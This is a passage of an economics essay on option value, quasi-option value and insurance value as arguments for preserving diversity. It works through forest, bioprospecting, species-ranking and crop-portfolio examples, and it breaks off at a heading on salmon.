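# Option value and insurance arguments for preserving diversity in long-run planning: what can be quantified

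## Option value, insurance and the numbers they need

Option value and insurance value are two reasons for preserving diversity when keeping fewer kinds of things would be cheaper or more profitable today. Conservationists use them to defend wild species, and plant breeders use them to defend seed collections. People who plan for the very long run have extended them to human settlements, cultures and the survival of humanity. The option argument is that we may later discover a use for something, but can benefit from it only if it still exists. The insurance argument is that different kinds of things seldom all fail at once, so keeping several kinds reduces the chance of losing everything.

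Preserving diversity has option value only if somebody learns something before choosing, whereas its insurance value does not depend on learning. Option value can matter even to a planner who does not mind risk. Both take only a short calculation once a planner has the probabilities and values. Some of those inputs come from records and some are modellers' guesses, but for others, especially those about the far future, it is doubtful that anyone could defend a figure.

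### How option value entered economics

The idea of option value began with Weisbrod's (1964) *Collective-consumption services of individual-consumption goods*. The paper considered goods that people buy rarely and unpredictably, and whose production, once stopped, can be restarted only at great cost or not at all. Its examples were national parks, hospitals and urban transit. Someone who may never need a hospital still gains from having one available, but the hospital cannot charge for that gain. A hospital that is well worth keeping may therefore not cover its costs from fees, and a public subsidy may be justified.

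Economists then tried to measure what Weisbrod had described. They defined the option price as the most a person would pay now to secure access later, before knowing whether the need would arise. They defined option value as the option price minus the expected consumer surplus, which is the benefit the person can expect from actual use beyond what the use costs. Option value arises from people's attitudes to risk and can be negative as well as positive. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's manual on cost-benefit analysis, adds that nobody can estimate option value without knowing the shape of people's preferences, and that leaving it out seems to cause no major error.

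A different question produced the sense that matters for long-run planning. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and in a separate paper Claude Henry, considered a decision to develop wild land. Development is irreversible, the benefits of preservation are uncertain, and time will bring information about them. A planner who replaces each unknown by its average and decides on the spot will develop too readily, because the calculation leaves out the chance to find out first. Arrow and Fisher called the missing amount quasi-option value. In symbols, with E for the expected (probability-weighted) value, it is

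E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop]).

The first term is what a planner gets by learning and then picking the better course, and the second is what the planner gets by picking the course that looks better on average. The first is never smaller than the second, because the planner can ignore what they learn. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the Concept of Option Value*, showed that this quantity, quasi-option value, is related to but distinct from the value of information, a standard idea in decision theory. Quasi-option value is the value of information conditional on the planner not developing in the first period. Hanemann also found that some of the results need changing when development can be partial. By the time of Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, this newer sense of option value had gained ground on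 the older one, and many economists had dropped the "quasi".

### A forest, and what waiting is worth

Suppose a government owns a forest. Clearing it for farmland yields 10, in any unit one likes. If the government preserves it, there is a probability of 0.2 that the forest holds something worth 40, and otherwise it is worth nothing. A cleared forest does not come back. The government can also wait, at a cost of 1, while botanists find out which kind of forest it has. The three courses come out as follows:

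- Develop now: 10
- Preserve now and for good: 0.2 × 40 = 8
- Wait, learn, then choose: 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 15

If the government must choose today, it should clear the land, which is worth 10, against 8 for keeping the forest. If it can wait, it should, because it can then avoid a mistake in either case, keeping the forest if it proves precious and farming the land if it does not. The forest itself is worth the same in the second and third lines. If the botanists learn nothing, the government pays its 1, clears the land anyway and ends with 9. The OECD makes the same general point that delay gains nothing where it cannot resolve the ignorance.

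If the government in this example waits, learning raises the result from 9 to 15, so the quasi-option value is 6. The freedom to wait is worth only 5, the difference between 15 and the 10 available today. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, in their 1994 book on investment, call this second figure option value. Fisher argued in 1997 that the two concepts were equivalent, but Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that they differ. Quasi-option value is the value of learning given postponement, while Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the net value of postponement given learning. If the cost of waiting rises to 7, waiting yields only 9, so the government should clear the forest at once. The freedom to wait is then worth nothing, but the quasi-option value is still 6.

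A positive quasi-option value does not prove that waiting is right. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, traced a published dispute to the mistaken belief that it does, and pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had never claimed this. Irreversibility lowers the benefits of developing, which the planner then weighs against the costs as usual. Quasi-option value corrects a calculation that left out the possibility of waiting. It is not a separate benefit to list beside timber and tourism, and an analyst who adds it to a calculation that already includes the possibility of waiting counts the value of waiting twice.

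All this assumes that whoever decides later decides well. Call that person or body the later chooser. It may be the same government in five years' time or a different one in fifty, and it may be corrupt, distracted or short of money. Let it preserve a precious forest only with probability r, and otherwise clear it for 10. Waiting then yields

0.2 × [40r + 10(1 − r)] + 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 9 + 6r,

which beats developing now only if r is greater than 1/6. That is a low bar, but it rests on a further assumption, that the later chooser never errs the other way. If it also preserves a worthless forest one time in ten, waiting loses another 0.8 and r must exceed 0.3.

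The gain from waiting rather than developing now equals the chance that learning changes the choice (0.2), times the stake when it does (30, since the land would have yielded 10 anyway), times the later chooser's competence (r), minus the cost of keeping the option (1). Because the first three terms are multiplied, their product is zero if no later chooser would use the option, however large the stake. If each of the three could be wrong by a factor of ten, their product could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

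Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, applied the method to a more realistic case, a perennial wild relative of corn that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Breeders might use it to produce corn that need not be sown every year. The supply and demand curves for American corn came from a simplified version of published estimates. Fisher and Hanemann assumed the rest: a 0.25 probability that preserving the site would bring any benefit, a best case worth $6.82 billion, and a rival development worth at most $7 billion with a 90 percent chance of some benefit. On these figures, the expected future benefits were $3.111 billion for development and $0.763 billion for preservation, but the option value was still $0.328 billion. Development should therefore go ahead only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than $0.328 billion. Fisher and Hanemann called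 the example partly realistic and partly hypothetical, and the hypothetical part includes the probability on which the result most depends.

Field estimates are scarce. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study by Bulte and colleagues of forests in Costa Rica, in which uncertainty justified keeping more forest but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world. It also describes a 2008 survey by Corrigan and colleagues about cleaner water in Clear Lake, Iowa, in which the price people put on losing the chance to learn for another year was more than 75 percent of what they would pay on average for the improvement. The survey had 158 respondents and recorded stated preferences, so it is weak evidence of how often learning would have changed anyone's mind.

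### When a choice is really an option

Something that might be useful later is an option only if it meets certain requirements. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari 2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, lists three: a credible right to act later, a bounded downside, and a meaningful decision still to make at that point. For the forest, this means that the government must still control the land when the botanists report, the cost of 1 must not rise to 7, and somebody must have both the power and the opportunity to act on the report.

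The list goes back to Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, who were worried about companies that justify open-ended projects by calling them options. The holder of an option on a share can see its value in the market, cannot alter the share, and faces an expiry date. None of this is true for a company developing a new technology. It can never prove that the technology has failed, only that it has not yet worked in this market with this much money. The managers running the project and the executives paying for it will disagree about when to stop. Stopping is what limits the loss, so if nobody can say what result would end the project, the company has ongoing costs but no real option.

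Long-run preservation has the same problem, because a species or an archive has no expiry date and no finding shows that it will never be useful. Adner and Levinthal note that a longer holding period raises both the calculated value of an option and the risk of overvaluing it. Over centuries, the calculation therefore tends to produce its highest values where nobody can check them. This is a reason to ask who will review the decision and on what evidence, rather than a reason to abandon preservation.

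The source of the information also matters. In the forest example, the botanists do their work while the trees stand. Fisher and Hanemann thought this was the usual case for environmental decisions, because research on a plant's medicinal properties does not require clearing its habitat. But an offshore oil field has to be drilled to find out whether it is worth exploiting. If only development can produce the information, the case for some development gets stronger, though how much depends on whether a single exploratory well is enough. In Tewari, the firm can deploy a system, run a small trial, or wait. Waiting costs nothing, but the firm learns nothing about its own operations. The trial is better than waiting exactly when the skill it builds is worth more than the trial costs.

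Waiting can also be irreversible, so the case for keeping options open is incomplete until it lists the options that close in the meantime. People who favour delaying cuts in greenhouse gas emissions point out that money spent on cuts can't be recovered and that the science will improve. But the OECD observes that the warming that builds up during the delay is also irreversible, so the planner faces a possible permanent loss either way. To include this risk in the forest calculation, suppose there is a probability e that the offer to develop lapses while the botanists are at work, so that the government has to keep the forest whatever they find. Waiting then yields 15 − 8e and is no longer worthwhile once e exceeds 5/8.

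### Insurance, and the event that destroys every copy

A farmer grows one crop that yields 100 in a good year and nothing in a bad one, at even odds. If the farmer plants half the land with a second crop that has the same yields and odds but varies independently, the harvest is 100 a quarter of the time, 50 half the time and nothing a quarter of the time. The average is 50 either way, but the total varies less, which economists and ecologists call the portfolio effect. This benefits a risk-averse farmer but not one who cares only about the average. If the farmer's satisfaction grows with the square root of the harvest, the single crop is worth the same as a certain harvest of 25, and the pair is worth the same as a certain 36. The difference, about 11, is the insurance value. It depends on the crops' actual odds and on the guess that the farmer's satisfaction follows the square root.

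Where the fear is of losing everything, the figure to work out is the probability that all the copies fail. Suppose there are n copies, each of which fails for reasons of its own with probability p. If the failures are independent, all n fail with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.1 and three copies that is 0.001. Now add a probability c of a common-cause failure, a single event that destroys all the supposedly independent copies at once. The probability of total loss becomes

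c + (1 − c)pⁿ.

With c = 0.05 and the same three copies, the probability of total loss is about 0.051, some fifty times higher than before. The table gives this probability for p = 0.1.

| Copies | c = 0 | c = 0.01 | c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.145 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0199 | 0.0595 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0110 | 0.0510 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0100 | 0.0500 |

Adding copies never brings the risk below c. In the last column, a second copy is well worth having, but a fourth or fifth is nearly useless. With three copies, cutting c from 0.05 to 0.01 reduces the risk more than any number of extra copies would. Diversity differs from plain redundancy because it lowers c. Three machines of different makes in different countries are much less likely to fail together than five identical machines in one building, where one fire or design fault could disable them all. An insurance argument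 for variety is therefore mostly a claim about c, whose value is usually unknown.

Nuclear engineers have this number for some equipment. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, describe how Idaho National Laboratory and the American nuclear regulator estimate it from operating records. They count the failure events in a group of redundant parts and calculate what share disabled two or three parts through the same cause. For one type of pump installed in pairs, the share that disabled both is about 1 percent. This share is not c itself, but a rough conversion shows how much it matters. If each pump failed on its own once in 1,000 starts, independent failures would disable both about once in a million starts. With a 1 percent share, common-cause failures would disable both about twenty times as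 often as independent failures.

The share also varies with the threat. For the same pump, it is about 3.5 percent among failures with an environmental cause, such as fire, vibration or debris, and about 1.5 percent among those caused by design. New data have also become scarcer. The database gained 32.8 common-cause events a year between 1997 and 2001 but only 3.3 a year between 2017 and 2020. Ma and colleagues count this among the biggest problems for future estimates, because the statistical method needs data on failures. If engineers struggle to keep the figure up to date for pumps, which are numerous and closely watched, an estimate of c for an event that has never happened will rest almost entirely on judgement.

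### Risk and deep uncertainty

Everything so far has treated the unknowns as risks. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the outcome is unknown but the probabilities are well specified, from uncertainty, where the probabilities are not well specified. Planners now speak of deep uncertainty, which RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines as a condition in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes. Some of these gaps harm the forest calculation more than others. Without the probability of 0.2, the government can still work out that waiting is the best of its three courses for any probability between 1/30 and 9/10, provided the later chooser is competent, and it may be confident that the true probability lies in that range. The OECD adds that waiting may itself bring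 better information about the probabilities. But the government cannot calculate such a range if it also lacks the value of 40, either because nobody can say what the forest might contain or because people disagree about whether its worth can be compared with that of farmland at all.

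## Wild species and the medicines not yet found in them

Companies search wild plants, animals and microbes for chemicals that they can turn into drugs, which is called bioprospecting. Economists have tried to estimate the value, for this one use, of what a forest might hold, which was assumed in the forest example. In the 1990s some conservationists hoped that drug companies would pay to protect tropical forests as a source of future medicines. The hope had some basis. Resources for the Future's 1997 article *Biodiversity Prospecting* reported that nearly 25 percent of prescription medicines in the United States contained active ingredients derived from plants, and that doctors were treating leukaemia with drugs from the rosy periwinkle of Madagascar.

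### The value of one more species

Simpson, Sedjo and Reid (1996), in *Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research*, calculated the most that drug companies should be willing to pay to keep one more species in existence, on top of all the others they could test. Suppose a company is looking for a treatment for one disease. Testing a species costs c. Each species has the same probability p of containing the treatment, independently of the others, and a success is worth R. The company tests species one at a time and stops at the first success, because a second source of the same drug is worth nothing to it. With n species available, the search is worth

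(pR − c) × [1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹].

Each term in the square brackets is the probability that the company gets as far as that test, and pR − c is the profit it can expect from the test. An extra species adds one more term at the end of the list, so its value per search is

(pR − c)(1 − p)ⁿ.

The company will test the extra species only if all n others have failed. If each test is likely to succeed, the company will almost certainly have found the drug already, making the extra species redundant, as coffee is for finding caffeine once it has been found in tea. If each test is unlikely to succeed, the extra species probably doesn't contain the drug either. The table shows the results for 250,000 species, a reward of $450 million and a cost of $3,600 per test.

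| Probability of success per species | Expected profit on one test | Chance that all 250,000 others fail | Value of one more species, per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 125,000 | $0 | 1 in 7 | $0 |
| 1 in 83,000 | $1,800 | 1 in 20 | $90 |
| 1 in 50,000 | $5,400 | 1 in 150 | $36 |
| 1 in 25,000 | $14,400 | 1 in 22,000 | $0.65 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $41,400 | 1 in 72 billion | under $0.000001 |

Simpson and colleagues used the probability in the second row, 0.000012. As Costello and Ward (2007) point out in *Search, bioprospecting and biodiversity conservation*, they chose the probability that makes the extra species worth the most, roughly 1/n + c/R, rather than measuring it. They then assumed 10.52 searches a year, enough to produce about ten new drugs, and a discount rate of 10 percent, which makes a permanent annual payment worth ten times one year's payment. The value of one more species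 is therefore about $90 × 10.52 × 10, or $9,430 if the $90 is left unrounded. This is an upper bound only with respect to p, since a larger reward or a lower discount rate would raise it.

Simpson and colleagues converted the value of a species into a value per hectare using the species-area curve, an ecological rule of thumb that the number of species grows with the area of habitat raised to a power z. They set z at 0.25, so losing 1 percent of a habitat eliminates about 0.25 percent of its species. Western Ecuador, the richest of the 18 areas they considered, had 8.75 plant species found nowhere else for every 1,000 hectares. Multiplying $9,430 by 0.25 and by 0.00875 gives about $21 a hectare. The same calculation gives $6.90 for Madagascar and 20 cents for the California Floristic Province, and few landowners would give up farming or logging for any of these amounts.

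These figures apply to the loss of one more species or hectare and are much less useful for estimating a large loss. On the same inputs, all 250,000 species together are worth about $15 billion to the companies, or $60,000 each on average. If half of them disappeared at random, the companies would lose about $2.7 billion, more than twice the product of 125,000 species and $9,430. They would also find about eight drugs a year instead of ten. Earlier studies had reported average values. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Value of Forest Ecosystems* considers these of limited use for policy because decisions usually concern one more piece of forest. But the marginal value is too low for a planner worried about losing most tropical forest over a century.

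The figures also leave out most of the people who benefit from a drug. R is what the company earns, but patients usually gain more from a medicine than they or their insurers pay for it. Simpson and Craft (1996), in *The Social Value of Using Biodiversity in New Pharmaceutical Product Research*, estimated the value to society as a whole at $2,888 a hectare for western Ecuador, about 140 times the value to companies. A government deciding whether the forest is worth keeping should start from the value to society, since the value to companies only indicates whether they will pay for conservation.

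### Knowing where to look

Rausser and Small (1999) argued in *Valuing Research Leads* that Simpson and colleagues got such low values because they had assumed companies test species in random order. In practice, companies use ecology, taxonomy and traditional medicine to choose where to start. For example, a plant that thrives among insects has probably evolved chemical defences against them. One search produced an anticoagulant fit for human trials after screening the venom of only seventy species of snake. The US National Park Service was issuing about 25 permits a year to collect samples from Yellowstone, whose hot springs contain unusual bacteria, and companies were spending a great deal of staff time negotiating access to remote places. This effort suggests that companies expected some species to be more promising than others.

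Rausser and Small showed that a promising species can be valuable even when species are plentiful. Suppose there are so many that the search is bound to succeed eventually, and one plant is ten times as likely as the rest to contain the drug. Testing it first saves the company nine tests on average, after allowing for the test on the plant itself. The plant is therefore worth nine times the cost of a test, or $32,400 per search if a test costs $3,600. In general it is worth

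c × (p₁ − p)/p,

where p₁ is the promising plant's probability of success and p is everyone else's. Rausser and Small call this an information rent. The reward R does not appear in the formula, so a more lucrative drug would not make the plant more valuable. Cheaper testing would make it less valuable, because there would be less to save.

They then estimated the value of 1,000-hectare parcels in the same 18 areas, using the density of plants found nowhere else to judge how promising each parcel was. They valued the best sites at around $9,000 a hectare, hundreds of times the earlier estimate. The table compares the three sets of estimates for some of the areas, in dollars per hectare.

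| Area | Simpson and colleagues: value to companies | Simpson and Craft: value to society | Rausser and Small: value to companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Ecuador | 20.6 | 2,888 | 9,177 |
| New Caledonia | 12.4 | 1,739 | 5,473 |
| Madagascar | 6.9 | 961 | 2,961 |
| Philippines | 4.7 | 652 | 1,973 |
| Tanzania | 2.1 | 290 | 811 |
| California Floristic Province | 0.2 | 29 | 0 |

Rausser and Small warned that these were not rigorous estimates, and that they were not claiming that unusual plants are a good guide to useful chemicals. Many readers still took the result as evidence that knowledge makes wild land valuable. Costello and Ward tested this by rerunning the model with the sites searched in a different order. If knowing where to look explained the high values, searching at random should have brought them back down to about $21. The value for western Ecuador fell only from $9,177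 to $8,836 when the company searched at random, and to $8,455 when it searched the worst sites first. About 93 percent of a site's value came from the chance that it would supply a drug no other site could, and that chance does not depend on the order of the search.

The gap came mostly from other differences between the two models, which Costello and Ward changed one at a time.

| Change from Simpson and colleagues to Rausser and Small | Multiplies the value by |
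|---|---|
| Counting 39,605 species in the 18 areas instead of 250,000 worldwide | 12.5 |
| Letting species increase in proportion to area (z of 1 instead of 0.25) | 4 |
| 26.43 searches a year instead of 10.52 | 2.5 |
| About $914 per species tested instead of $3,600 | 2.5 |
| A minor coding error in the discounting | 1.1 |
| Allowing sites to differ in quality | 1.2 |
| Searching the best sites first | 1.04 |

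Costello and Ward conclude that efficient search explains 4 percent of the increase and parameter choices, including differences in quality between sites, explain 96 percent. In dollars, the parameters alone explain about 77 percent of the increase and the differences in quality about 19 percent. Rausser and Small could reasonably attribute some of that 19 percent to information, since a company will pay extra for a better site only if it knows which sites are better.

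The largest factor in the table is also open to dispute. Leaving out the species outside the 18 areas multiplied the value by 12.5, which would be a real effect of information if companies knew those species were not worth testing. Costello and Ward accept that information might be worth a great deal if it lets a company drop most of its candidates. But Rausser and Small offered no evidence that the other 210,000 plants were useless, and Costello and Ward consider it unrealistic to leave them out. Rausser and Small also chose the cost of testing rather than measuring it, picking the figure that made the worst site worth nothing.

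### Better inputs, and what the searches found

Neither group of researchers had set out to justify its inputs, so Costello and Ward collected published estimates of each input. Some came from records, including drug revenues from a sample of 110 new drugs, trial costs from two industry studies, and testing costs of $4,000 to $18,000 per species from laboratories that do such work. They based the discount rate, from 1 to 10 percent, on journal articles about how to choose one, and noted that the range matched the spread of opinion in a survey of 2,160 economists. Estimates of the probability of success ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 40,000.

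Costello and Ward then tried every combination of five evenly spaced values for each input. Across these combinations, the estimated value of the richest land in the world averaged $1.23 a hectare, and the most favourable combination gave about $300. When they allowed some species to be more promising than others, the average rose to $14. They concluded that companies would not pay for much conservation.

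The average of $1.23 depends heavily on how the probabilities were spaced. Of the five values, only the lowest, 1 in 40,000, leaves a real chance that a search of 250,000 species will fail. The next is about 1 in 3,700, which makes discovery practically certain without the extra species. Four-fifths of the combinations therefore add almost nothing to the average, and a range with more values near the low end would have raised it. The conclusion that companies will pay little is probably safe, since even the best case was only $300. The average is a poor guide to the true value, though, because nobody knows the probability to within a factor of ten.

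Costello and Ward also calculated that if a mass extinction left only 62,500 plant species, the average value of the richest land would rise to $700 a hectare. The market would therefore begin to pay for conservation only after most of the species that might yield medicines were extinct.

Actual deals between companies and species-rich countries fit the low estimates. In the best-known agreement, the drug company Merck invested less than $5 million with INBio, Costa Rica's national biodiversity institute. INBio announced its first commercial products in October 2005, from a partnership with another company, Diversa. One was an enzyme for manufacturing cotton and the other was a fluorescent protein used as a marker, so neither was a medicine.

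Many drugs come from living things, but from only a small number of species. *Theories of Biodiversity Value* (Maier 2012) discusses a survey of the 150 most prescribed brand-name drugs in the United States in 1993. It found that 57 percent contained a compound derived from or patterned on one found in nature, but that these compounds came from only about twenty species, including horses, sheep and *Penicillium* mould. The 119 plant-derived drugs in use worldwide in 1991 came from 90 of the roughly 270,000 described plant species. Many celebrated candidates have failed, including a painkiller based on an Ecuadorian frog's poison, which caused too many side effects. Maier estimates that most candidate substances never reach clinical trials, and that about one in eight of those that do passes all three phases.

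Maier infers that even a very large extinction would leave medicine with the species it relies on. This is convincing for existing drugs, because people already farm the source or make the compound in a factory. It is less convincing for drugs nobody has found. People test what is close at hand, so a list of past successes will be full of common species whatever the rare ones contain. The 90 plants also don't give an estimate of p, because nobody has thoroughly tested most of the other 270,000.

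Better technology might change both p and c, for instance if computers could predict which species contain useful compounds or robots could test them cheaply. But under the formula, even if testing cost nothing, one more average species could never be worth more than about R/(2.7n) per search, whatever the probability of success. With a reward of $450 million and 250,000 species, that limit is $662. At 10.52 searches a year and a 10 percent discount rate, it comes to about $70,000 per species, or $150 a hectare in western Ecuador. With 5 million species, the lower end of the range given in the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment's *New Products and Industries from Biodiversity* (2005), the limit would be $33 per search. Raising p beyond a certain point reduces the value of conserving another species, because the search succeeds sooner and needs fewer species.

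Faster testing does not make wild species much more valuable either. Simpson and Sedjo's *Investments in Biodiversity Prospecting and Incentives for Conservation* (1996) adds the time each test takes to the model. A company that tests faster reaches the last species on its list sooner, so that species is worth slightly more today. But testing cannot be faster than instantaneous, and companies would already have bought faster equipment if the last species were worth much to them. A method that picked out a few promising species could still make those species valuable, as Rausser and Small argue, but it would not raise the value of the rest.

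### Choosing which species to save

The models so far treat species as independent draws, and most treat them as equally promising. A conservation agency with a limited budget has to choose between particular species, only some of which have close relatives. In papers published between 1992 and 1998, the economist Martin Weitzman developed a measure of diversity and a rule for making this choice.

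The measure starts from the distance between each pair of species, such as the difference in their DNA. Remove one species from a set and measure its distance from its closest relative among those that remain. Add that distance to the diversity of the remaining set, worked out in the same way. The diversity of the whole set is the largest total that any order of removal can give:

V(S) = max over i of [V(S without i) + d(i, S without i)].

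In a hypothetical group of three species, A and B separated from each other 2 million years ago and from C 10 million years ago. If we measure distance in millions of years since separation, losing C reduces diversity by 10, while losing A reduces it by only 2 as long as B survives. If B dies out, losing A as well reduces diversity by another 10, because A is the last member of its branch. A is therefore partly insurance against losing B. If B has a 90 percent chance of surviving, A's expected contribution is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8.

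Weitzman's rule, from his 1998 paper on what he called the Noah's Ark problem, ranks species by

(D + U) × ΔP / C,

where D is a species' expected contribution to diversity, U is the direct benefit people get from it, ΔP is the increase in its chance of survival that a project would bring, and C is the project's cost. Suppose a project for species A would raise its chance of survival by 0.4, and a project for species C, at the same cost, would raise its chance by 0.1. People enjoy seeing A, which counts for 1, and nobody has any particular use for C. Per unit of cost, A scores (2.8 + 1) × 0.4 = 1.52 and C scores 10 × 0.1 = 1. The agency should save A first, even though C is much more distinctive, because the money does more for A. If the project would raise A's chance by only 0.2, A scores 0.76 and C comes first.

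D can come largely from measurements, but ΔP is usually someone's judgement, and in this example it decides the result. Weitzman's own application, published in 1993, also combined measurement with judgement. It covered the world's fifteen species of crane, using distances from DNA comparisons and extinction probabilities estimated by experts. The rule also adds U to D, so both must be in the same unit. Someone has to decide how many million years of separate evolution are worth as much as the pleasure of watching a crane, which can't be measured in a laboratory. A paper on biodiversity for the Copenhagen Consensus, a project that compares the costs and benefits of policies, cites Weitzman's view that such measures are useful for guiding how people think about conservation, even if the model has to remain very abstract.

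### Evolutionary history as a stand-in for unknown uses

Because nobody can list the features of species that will prove useful in a hundred years, the biologist Daniel Faith proposed in 1992 that conservationists should protect as much evolutionary history as possible. Phylogenetic diversity measures this history as the total length of the branches connecting a set of species on the evolutionary tree, usually in millions of years. In the example above, with the tree starting at the common ancestor of all three species, C's branch is 10 long, the branch shared by A and B is 8, and their separate branches are 2 each, for a total of 22. Losing C would reduce the total to 12, and losing A would reduce it to 20. Weitzman's measure gives the same losses when distances come from such a tree.

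Species that have evolved separately for a long time are expected to differ in more features, including features nobody has noticed. *Phylogenetic diversity in conservation* explains that the target is this variety of features, and that branch length is a way of estimating it. *Assessing the utility of conserving evolutionary history* points out that the argument holds only if more evolutionary history brings more variety in features, and more variety in features brings more future benefits.

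Faith (2021), in *Valuation and Appreciation of Biodiversity*, gives the example of people in Nepal, New Zealand and the Cape of South Africa who independently came to use three related plants for the same medicinal property, inherited from a common ancestor. This suggests that a plant's position on the evolutionary tree helps predict its useful features. But it also means that the three plants are partly redundant as sources of this property, so losing one would matter less than if each had been unique. Phylogenetic diversity allows for this by counting their shared branch once, whereas the search model treats them as three independent chances. The example gives less support to spreading protection evenly over the tree. If related plants tend to share useful chemistry, a company looking for drugs should start with the relatives of plants that have already supplied some, and these may be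 a small part of the tree.

IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses the state of biodiversity, has adopted the argument. One of its 18 categories of what nature does for people, "maintenance of options", covers the capacity of ecosystems, habitats, species and genotypes to keep options open for a good quality of life. Its 2019 global assessment used expected losses of phylogenetic diversity in several groups of organisms as an indicator for this category, and reported a decline since 1970. The same measure has been proposed for monitoring progress under the Convention on Biological Diversity.

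This is a reasonable indicator of change. It can show that the world is losing branches of the evolutionary tree and which losses are largest, but not what the losses are worth, because it includes neither the probability that anyone will find a use for a feature nor the value of that use. A government choosing between saving 50 million years of evolutionary history and building a hospital could get the size of the first from IPBES, but not a way to compare it with the second.

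### Diseases and pests are unknown uses too

Maier makes two main objections to arguments of this kind. The first is that preserving more species also preserves more harmful ones. By some estimates, parasites outnumber free-living species four to one, so a policy of preserving variety as such will preserve many parasites. The second is that people who appeal to option value rarely estimate it. Maier accuses Faith of treating the mere mention of option value as enough to settle doubts about what biodiversity is worth.

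Maier imagines a conservation project to show that option value could be negative. The project turns out worse than development 60 percent of the time, and much worse 20 percent of the time. It turns out well in almost all the remaining cases, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving a plant that contains a very valuable drug. The gains and losses roughly cancel on average, so a cautious person might refuse to pay anything for the project, or even demand payment to accept it. Its option value would then be zero or negative. This is a fair criticism of anyone who takes a positive value for granted, but it applies to the older definition of option value, which depends on attitudes to risk. Quasi-option value, the gain from being able to act on what one learns, cannot be negative, though it may be zero or too small to justify the cost of conservation.

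The objection about harm is more serious, because people in the future cannot always ignore what has been kept. They can leave a useless plant alone, but not a new disease or crop pest. If saving a species brings a probability h of a harm that costs H, the species' value per search has to be set against an expected cost of hH. Redundancy reduces only the benefit, since a second source of the same drug is worth nothing, while a second disease adds its damage to that of the first. A one-in-a-billion chance of a pandemic costing $10 trillion has an expected cost of $10,000, which would outweigh the $9,430 that Simpson and colleagues calculated for an extra species. Nobody has the evidence to say whether the true chance for an unstudied species is higher or lower than that.

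Conservationists can reasonably answer that they can leave known pests and pathogens out of their plans, and that a rare orchid is a less likely source of a pandemic than a virus. Many also argue that diverse ecosystems protect people from infection, so saving species could reduce the harm, although Maier doubts this too. IPBES recognises that nature's contributions to people can be negative. But a branch of parasites counts towards phylogenetic diversity in the same way as a branch of medicinal plants, so the indicator for "maintenance of options" does not distinguish useful options from threats.

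Faith's main reply is that many species are useful today, so keeping a large number of them will maintain a steady flow of benefits. Some unexpected benefits arise outside medicine. *Conserving avian evolutionary history can effectively safeguard future benefits for people* mentions insect-eating birds that raise coffee yields by controlling pests. Past discoveries are some evidence that more will follow, and the argument does not require predicting any of them. But it supports preserving a broad sample of species. In the search model, losing half of all plants reduces the flow of new drugs by only about a fifth, and with a higher probability of success it would hardly reduce it at all. The argument therefore gives little reason to save every species, except where one has no close relatives or provides something that nothing else can. *In defence of biodiversity* relies on a similar condition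 when it argues that biodiversity could matter greatly even if it were valuable only for its uses, provided that those uses are very important and nothing else could take its place.

Faith also argues that we value these options because we care about future generations. This is a reason to question the discount rate, though it does not establish how large the benefits are. At 10 percent a year, a drug discovered in fifty years counts for less than 1 percent of its value, while at 1 percent a year it counts for about 61 percent. With every other input unchanged, the lower rate would raise the value of one more species from $9,430 to about $94,300. More than a third of that sum would come from drugs found over a century from now. This assumes that companies will still be searching wild plants and that each drug will still be worth $450 million.

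## Crops, fisheries and seed vaults

Harvests are easier to study than undiscovered medicines because people have counted fish and weighed crops for decades. Comparing varied harvests with uniform ones in these records shows how much variety steadies a harvest. Putting a price on that steadiness also requires a measure of how much people dislike risk, which the records don't contain.

### The insurance value of one more kind

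The economist Stefan Baumgärtner proposed a definition of insurance value in 2007. It starts from the risk premium, the amount of average income that a manager would give up in exchange for certainty. For the farmer in the earlier example, it was 25 with one crop and about 14 with two. The insurance value of biodiversity is the rate at which the risk premium falls as biodiversity rises. If v measures biodiversity and R(v) is the risk premium, then

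V(v) = −R′(v).

This comes on top of the value of whatever the ecosystem produces (Fiegenbaum, 2024, *Complementing Carbon Credits from Forest-Related Activities with Biodiversity Insurance and Resilience Value*).

Suppose a manager's risk premium is proportional to the variance of income, so that R = (a/2) × variance, where a measures the dislike of risk. Income comes in equal shares from v crops or fish stocks. Each would give a variance of s² if it supplied all the income, and the correlation between any two is k, where 0 means that they vary independently and 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together. The variance of the total is then

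s²(k + (1 − k)/v),

and the insurance value is V(v) = (a/2)s²(1 − k)/v². The table shows the risk premium for a manager who would pay 16 a year to be rid of the risk from a single crop.

| Number of crops | k = 0 | k = 0.25 | k = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 14 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 13 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 12.4 |
| No limit | 0 | 4 | 12 |

Adding crops never reduces the risk below a share k of the original, much as extra copies never bring the risk of total loss below the chance of a common-cause failure. With k at 0.25, the second crop saves 6 a year, while going from four crops to ten saves only 1.8. The manager can estimate s and k from harvest records, but a has to come from surveys, people's past choices or a guess, and doubling a doubles every number in the table.

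More variety can also increase risk. If a farmer moves half the land to a second crop whose yields are uncorrelated with the first crop's and have twice the standard deviation, the variance of the harvest rises by a quarter. Quaas, Baumgärtner and De Lara found in *Insurance value of natural capital* (2019) that this insurance value can be negative, depending on how the ecosystem behaves and on its user's attitudes to risk and time.

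### Salmon that do not all fail together

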